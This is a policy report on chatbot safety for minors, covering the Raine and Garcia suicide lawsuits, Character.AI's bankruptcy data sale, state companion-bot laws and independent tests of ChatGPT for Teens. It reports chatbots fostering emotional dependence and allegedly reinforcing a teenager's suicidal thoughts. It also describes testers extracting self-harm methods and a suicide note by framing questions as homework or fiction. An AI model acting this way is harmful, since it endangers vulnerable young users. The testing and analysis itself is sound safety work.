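The parties also disagree about why ChatGPT behaved as it did. In October 2025, the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide before Adam died. Outsiders can compare published versions of those rules, but only internal documents and testimony could show the company's reasons. When OpenAI filed its answer that November, the case was heading for a jury trial, and no court had decided whether ChatGPT caused his death.

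#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court that October. According to the summary of her complaint in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), Garcia alleged that a manipulative chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

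The complaint reproduced parts of the conversations, including affectionate messages sent shortly before he died. It also described what his family had seen, such as his withdrawal from activities he used to enjoy, which a chat log alone would not have shown.

Character.AI said in 2024 that Sewell had edited several of the chatbot's replies to make them more sexually explicit, which the app allowed users to do. In a log that contained only the final text, those edits would appear to be the chatbot's words. Investigators need both the original replies and the edit history to determine what a chatbot wrote, so any rule on keeping records should cover both.

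In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge generally assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling didn't establish what had caused Sewell's death. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, on undisclosed terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case in October, according to Jones. There will be no verdict, and much of what the companies handed over may never become public.

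#### What courts can add

A civil jury decides what is more likely than not in one person's case, which is a narrower question than regulators usually ask. Even if a jury found that a chatbot contributed to a particular death, the risk to other users would remain unknown. Families who sue are also an unusual group, since they have discovered the conversations, found a lawyer and been able to face years of litigation.

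Lawsuits can provide evidence of how a harm can happen and what a company knew. The Raine and Garcia complaints both describe conversations that became more intimate over months, which is a good reason for regulators to require long test conversations. Settlements can cut off this evidence. A legislature could reduce the loss by voiding any settlement term that stops a family from giving safety evidence to a regulator.

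### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Under Chapter 11, a court supervises a company while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Character Technologies' assets included one of the largest collections of private conversations between young people and chatbots.

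Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors. It included chat histories, IP addresses, location-related data and the internal risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. It was formed one day before Character.AI selected it.

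The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially chats from when users were minors, and that the proposed agreement did not limit what the buyer could do with the data. The judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

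Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won certain legal claims and a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. As of December 5, the court had not approved either sale. A hearing was due on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expected to complete the sales around December 31.

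#### Minors' records

Character.AI now says it will not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to Smirks and Pangs. It describes the deal as the transfer of a working platform and says adults will keep their characters and chat histories. It denies reports that it is selling data to a data buyer.

This meets part of the states' objection, but the promise may not cover everyone who used the app as a child. A user who was 16 in 2023 is 19 now and may have an adult account containing conversations from before they turned 18. Children who gave a false age may also appear as adults.

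The company's announcement also doesn't explain what will happen to the minors' records that stay behind. A company that has sold its business has little reason to keep paying to store them. Deleting them would protect the children's privacy but destroy evidence. The chats could show what the characters wrote to children, and the risk scores could show which children the company considered in danger and when. With both, researchers might be able to compare flagged children with others who chatted just as much.

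Companies normally have to preserve evidence relevant to a lawsuit they face or expect. But Garcia's case is over, and a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. It generally doesn't pause government enforcement, such as the Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit accusing Character.AI of using children's personal disclosures to improve its models. A family that hasn't yet discovered its child's conversations can't ask anyone to preserve them.

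Adam's Law won't help in time because its duty to keep records and its ban on selling children's personal information start in July 2027, about six months after the planned sale. They also apply only to operators that admit children, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in 2025.

#### Models as evidence

Deleting the chats wouldn't necessarily remove them from the company's models. Jones points out that models can retain personal information from training data, and that the FTC has ordered other companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The states have asked the court to exclude sensitive data and the models trained on it. According to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied.

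If children's data was used unlawfully, a company shouldn't profit from the resulting model. But an investigator may need that model to find out how a character would have responded to a lonely 14-year-old, because the chats show only its responses to past messages. Destroying the commercial copies while a court keeps one under seal would serve both purposes.

The court could treat the minors' records similarly. An independent custodian, paid from the sale proceeds, could store them encrypted and release them only to the user, a family with a legal right to them, or an investigator with a court order. Researchers could run approved analyses without taking any conversations away. After a fixed period, the custodian would delete any records not needed for an open case.

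The US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases, has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, who could advise the judge on such an arrangement. Some evidence should survive whatever the court decides, because the company has had to answer questions from the FTC and Australia's eSafety Commissioner. But neither regulator asked for every conversation, so most of the chats exist only in the company's records.

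## What the rules require and what companies do

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Those laws mostly cover what a company must disclose and how it must respond to a suicidal user. They rarely require the company to find out whether the response works. Outside groups have begun to check this, mainly on ChatGPT, and have found that several protections work less well than a parent would expect.

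### Twelve state laws

Three lawyers compared twelve state companion bot laws in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The comparison leaves out Adam's Law, which Newsom signed nine days after it appeared, and a chatbot law that New York's governor signed in October.

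| Requirement | States |
| --- | --- |
| Tell users that the chatbot is an AI | All 12 |
| Have a protocol for detecting suicidal or self-harming users and referring them to help | All 12 |
| Take extra measures to protect minors | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) |
| Escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages | Colorado, Georgia (in Georgia, only in proportion to the risk of sexual content) |

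None of these rules requires companies to measure harm. The extra requirements for minors are usually "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for spending longer with the chatbot, along with parental controls. A company could do all of this without counting how often its chatbot discourages children from confiding in an adult.

An inspector can check the disclosure rule by opening the app, but the crisis rule is harder to check. Most of the laws require an operator to have a crisis protocol in order to offer the chatbot in the state, and some require the operator to publish it. Suppose the operator of Lena's chatbot has published a protocol under which the chatbot gives a crisis line number to anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts. The chatbot followed that protocol when it gave Lena the number in the fourth week, but the protocol doesn't cover the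 remark about not worrying her mother.

Connecticut goes further and bars operators from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This gives companies a reason to test, since they can hardly know what is foreseeable otherwise, but it also discourages testing, because one bad reply in 10,000 test conversations would show that the chatbot is capable of such an interaction. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 had the same weakness.

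#### Hawaii's and Oregon's standards

Two states mention the quality of the crisis protocol. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243 has a similar requirement in its section on yearly reports, although Tobey and colleagues list only Hawaii's.

An operator could meet this standard by having the chatbot ask questions from a screening questionnaire validated on patients, or by running a classifier that agrees with clinicians' labels. The standard doesn't limit how many cases the method may miss. A classifier could be backed by a published study and still catch only a fifth of suicidal users, which would make it nearly useless. The rule would be much more meaningful if operators also had to report the method's sensitivity and specificity.

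If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, Oregon requires the operator to provide "additional intervention" and to use clinical best practices and expertise to design it. But clinicians disagree about the best reply to a suicidal user, so two operators could follow respectable advice and build quite different interventions. The rule also wouldn't have applied to Lena, who stopped writing two days after her first hint.

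Both standards govern how an operator designs its response. To learn whether the response works, a state would have to ask how often it was triggered, what the chatbot wrote next and, where possible, what the person did. Colorado's attorney general, who released proposed rules for the state's law on August 11, could settle these details more easily than a legislature, because an agency can revise its rules as tests improve.

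### What companies publish

OpenAI publishes test scores and prevalence estimates for self-harm, psychosis and emotional reliance, and has promised to include tests for users under 18 in its system cards. The Youth AI Safety Institute credits OpenAI for this promise but notes that the company has published no safety data on individual features. For example, parents can't look up how many hard conversations about suicide lead to an alert, although GPT-5's test scores on such conversations are public.

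Anthropic has published its analysis of real conversations with Claude. It doesn't allow users under 18, so it has less reason to report on them, though some minors will have lied about their age. For companion apps, some of the most specific public figures come from answers that eSafety required companies to give.

Outside reviewers have examined a wider range of products. Common Sense Media (2025) and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. All four had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognize mental health conditions common among young people. In *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), Common Sense Media had already judged Character.AI, Nomi and Replika an unacceptable risk for minors, and it has since warned that xAI's Grok isn't safe for teenagers either.

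When nearly every product gets a bad rating, a regulator can't use the ratings to decide which product to investigate first. The underlying counts are more useful, and the most detailed ones are about ChatGPT.

### Independent checks of ChatGPT's teen protections

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and filters for accounts that belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in the weeks before the launch and again afterwards, more than 4,000 prompts in all. The institute published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

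Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered a 13-year-old who sent them:

| ChatGPT's reply | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
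| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be, though the change varied widely by topic. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of its responses to prompts about depression before the launch and 3% after it. The rate fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol.

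Giving fewer hotline numbers isn't always worse. A referral to a doctor may suit a depressed teenager better, and ChatGPT offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't need them. The rise in the last row is also welcome. It therefore makes sense to score the four kinds of help separately, which would have revealed the failure in Lena's case.

Another change, a drop in questions to the user, looks clearly bad. Virtually all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. In one test message, a teenager wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. Anyone trying to help would first need to ask where the friend was.

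In a tester's long conversation about hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT also interrupted with a prompt to pick which of two replies they preferred, though a person in a psychotic episode is a poor judge of which is better.

The clinicians judged many replies medically sound. ChatGPT refused to set a calorie minimum for a girl who was restricting her food, and it refused to help her hide her habits from her mother. The reviewers found that ChatGPT didn't directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

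The comparison has two main weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed. This omission matters more for judging a reply's quality than for checking whether it contains a hotline number.

#### Features that parents can't see working

The institute tested several other promises that OpenAI had made about the product:

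| OpenAI's promise | What testers found |
| --- | --- |
| No romantic or sexual roleplay | ChatGPT refused every explicit request, but sometimes played along with milder ones, such as being asked whether it was cheating |
| No encouragement of emotional dependence | When a user's friends worried about how much they chatted, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me" |
| Break reminders | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages |
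| Estimating age from how people use the app | No account registered to a 19-year-old switched to the teen version in seven days |

The result on emotional dependence is worrying because ChatGPT handled risks from other people much better. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when a tester described an aggressive brother or a stranger online, but rarely did so when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

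For the age test, researchers sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and summer camp. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that it was talking to a 13-year-old but still didn't turn on the teen protections. This could matter legally, because most of the twelve laws protect minors once a company knows or has reason to know their age. A company would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to know a user's age when its product had just repeated it. A parent who saw such a reply might also wrongly assume that the protections were on.

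#### Parental alerts

The institute's new accounts triggered no parental alerts, even after an hour of explicit messages, but its long-running tests triggered four. On one account, the first alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and the second arrived three days after it. On another account, after the launch, both alerts arrived within an hour.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history more than on how serious a message is. OpenAI explained that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours, a requirement it has since added to its help page.

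A second test, a week after the institute published, casts doubt on both explanations. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported it in *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* gives many of the details. The researchers set up four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day. From October 13 to 16, they asked each account the same 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs.

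The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test.

The two quick warnings show that an account can trigger an alert without weeks of sensitive conversations. The three-hour delay doesn't explain why the other two parents received no warning. A small team of OpenAI reviewers decides whether to contact a parent, so they may have made different decisions in these cases, or the system may work differently in different countries. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which conversations reached a reviewer.

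Four accounts are far too few to estimate how often alerts fail. If the four were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. With 100 accounts in one country, the margin of error would shrink to about 10 percentage points.

News reports made the failures look even more frequent by counting messages. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) is accurate about the institute's second account, but a parent doesn't need an alert for every prompt. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", although two of its four parents received some notification. A better measure is the share of parents who receive a useful warning in time. The alerts still did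 badly by that measure on eating disorders, because none of the Center's four parents was notified about them.

Neither group tested for false alarms, so a system that alerted every parent every day would have passed both tests. A fuller test would include accounts that discuss a sad novel, a health class or a friend's problems, and would report how many of these accounts triggered an alert to a parent. It would also record how long alerts took to arrive. The institute says some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure, so a fast response is possible, though those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT.

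#### Two tests that disagree about harmful answers

The Center's researchers also judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes trying to get a harmful answer to each of the 71 questions it had answered safely, often by presenting the question as homework or fiction. They succeeded with another 49, for a total of 98 of 120, or 82%. The harmful answers included ways to self-harm and a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

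This is hard to reconcile with the institute's finding, a few weeks earlier, that ChatGPT generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. The groups asked different questions and may have defined harmful answers differently. The Center counted some answers as harmful even though they included crisis resources, which is reasonable if the rest of the answer was dangerous. The Center also used only free accounts, while the institute used both free and paid ones. Running both sets of questions on both kinds of account, with the same clinicians grading the answers, would show which difference mattered.

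OpenAI said it was reviewing the Center's findings and objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products. The objection is a weak answer to the claim that ChatGPT gives dangerous information to users who say they are 13, though it would be a good one to a ranking that put ChatGPT below its competitors.

The researchers chose hard questions, so neither percentage shows how often ordinary teenagers receive bad answers. The 82% mainly measures how well the safeguards withstand persistence. Some users might persist, including a determined teenager in crisis, but most people won't spend 20 minutes trying to get around a refusal.

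#### Complaints without replies

The Center for Countering Digital Hate has also checked what happens when users complain. The title of its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* indicates that the group reported harmful ChatGPT content 20 times and got one response. OpenAI may have read and used the other reports without replying, but users can't tell whether it did, and people who hear nothing are less likely to report again.

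Adam's Law won't require operators to answer such reports either. A regulator could test reporting channels by submitting a few dozen reports, some urgent and some trivial, and later asking the operator what it did with each.

### Where the gaps come from

#### Duties that haven't started

Many of the gaps exist because the rules haven't taken effect. Nine of the twelve state laws start in 2027, as do the risk assessments under Adam's Law. No federal law specifically requires a chatbot company to test for harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a case for stricter legislation by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Until the new requirements take effect, companies can choose when to announce protections. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but didn't launch them until September 10. During those three weeks, parents who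 had linked accounts could have relied on alerts that weren't available yet.

#### Google and the definition of a companion chatbot

Other gaps will remain because some laws leave out certain products or groups of users. Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and keep up a relationship over time. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts some business tools or narrow uses, such as characters in video games.

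These definitions matter a lot to companies. McQue (2026) reports in NPR's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has helped draft state bills while pushing for loopholes, and that tech companies want wording that would exempt some of their key products.

A law that exempted general assistants would miss most of the conversations in which people seek emotional support. But companies have a fair argument for narrow definitions, because someone who uses an assistant to fix a spreadsheet doesn't need regular reminders that it isn't human, and the people who build a product often know best which rules would be pointless. Lawmakers could exempt specific uses instead of whole products, so that an assistant would need a crisis protocol when a student like Lena starts to write about her friends, but not when it helps with a spreadsheet.

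Consulting companies is a normal part of lawmaking. The public could judge the resulting rules better if legislatures published the wording each company proposed and named the products that wording would exempt.

Many rules also leave out adults. The crisis protocols cover them, but the rules against manipulation and dependence mostly protect minors. Most of these laws give a 30-year-old who stops seeing friends because of a chatbot little protection beyond a reminder that the chatbot is a machine.

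#### Tests that companies choose and keep

Some gaps would remain even if every law were in force and covered every product. OpenAI decides what its tests measure, and it can publish a score for emotional reliance without testing whether ChatGPT tells a lonely teenager to keep chatting. The institute asked OpenAI to publish what triggers an alert and how long it should take to arrive, because outsiders can only guess at both. A company might reasonably keep the exact trigger secret so that teenagers can't avoid it, but that reason doesn't apply to the delay or the share of real emergencies the alerts miss.

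Regulators could deal with both problems by choosing some of the tests themselves and publishing the results, naming the company. The confidential assessments under Adam's Law won't do that. The EU has the power to run its own tests but has not yet shown how it will use that power on mental health.

#### Duties that companies may be breaking

It is hard to say whether any company is breaking the current laws on user harm. The institute ran its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area, where SB 243 has applied since January 2026. The law requires a companion chatbot to remind a user to take a break at least every three hours if the operator knows the user is a minor. The testers saw no reminder in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts, spread over several chats.

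This doesn't prove a violation. OpenAI could argue that each new chat restarts the three-hour count, that the sessions were too short to require a reminder, or that ChatGPT isn't a companion chatbot under the law. The first argument would defeat the rule's purpose, since a teenager who opens a new chat hasn't taken a break. California could settle the matter by stating that the three hours mean time in the app and then testing a few accounts for four hours.

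If a law requires a crisis protocol but sets no success rate, a prosecutor has to argue about how many failures show that the protocol is inadequate. In the institute's tests, for example, ChatGPT named no hotline in 23% of its replies to prompts on suicide and self-harm that called for help. Some of the prompts were about a friend in danger, and a rule about the user's own suicidal thoughts may not cover them.

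States can also use older laws. In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. Oregon's companion chatbot law doesn't take effect until 2027, so the state presumably relies on broader rules, such as those against deceiving consumers. The Center says its earlier research is helping Oregon's case, so independent tests may have legal consequences even where no law requires a company to run tests.

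### A duty of care or lighter rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would show they had met it by running safety tests for minors and publishing the results. If a child were harmed, a court could consider whether the company had done enough.

The best argument for this approach is that voluntary promises are easy to abandon. The group cites a finding that AI companies have followed only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Commercial incentives also work against such promises. According to leaked documents, Meta trained chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". A company that drops such a feature on its own may lose users to a competitor that keeps it, but a rule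 that applies to all companies removes that disadvantage.

The group argues that such a law could probably have made OpenAI find and fix the weak crisis referrals before it launched ChatGPT for Teens. That is plausible because the institute found the problem with only 201 prompts. But a duty of care alone doesn't specify which tests to run. OpenAI could have reported that encouragement to talk to a trusted adult had risen to 94%, left out the hotlines, and called its precautions reasonable. Requiring every company to run the same minimum set of tests would close that loophole. It would also help companies, which otherwise learn what "reasonable" means only after someone sues them.

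Ambrose (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for regulation but objects to vague definitions of harm, age checks for everyone, time limits and bans. Ambrose worries most that dozens of different state laws will cost companies a lot while doing little to protect children. States have introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

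The twelve existing laws partly support Ambrose's argument. A company may have to show different notices at different times depending on the state, and nobody knows whether repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human make users less attached to it. The money spent on compliance might do more good if companies used it to find out which safeguards work. Ambrose also recommends funding more research and setting rules for conversations in which a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Few supporters of a duty of care would oppose either recommendation.

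Ambrose would rely heavily on parental controls, because families differ and parents know their own children. A 17-year-old with no history of trouble may need less supervision than an anxious 13-year-old. But parents can choose well only if the controls work, and the alerts failed in both independent tests. The alerts also don't cover teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account, and a teenager can end the link at any time. If lawmakers want parents to be the main supervisors, they have more reason to require companies to test these controls and publish how often they fail.

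Ambrose also warns against making a scapegoat of sycophancy, which surely doesn't explain every harm. But in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social contacts. A law could address this without banning flattery by requiring companies to measure it, which would cost far less than redesigning a product for each state.

One of Ambrose's proposals, which would help whichever side wins, is to let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps would receive that signal without collecting identity documents, and ChatGPT would not need to infer whether an account registered to a 19-year-old belongs to a seventh-grader. The signal would miss children whose parents never turned it on and those who borrow an adult's phone. A regulator could measure how many it misses by having testers repeat the institute's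 age test on marked and unmarked devices.
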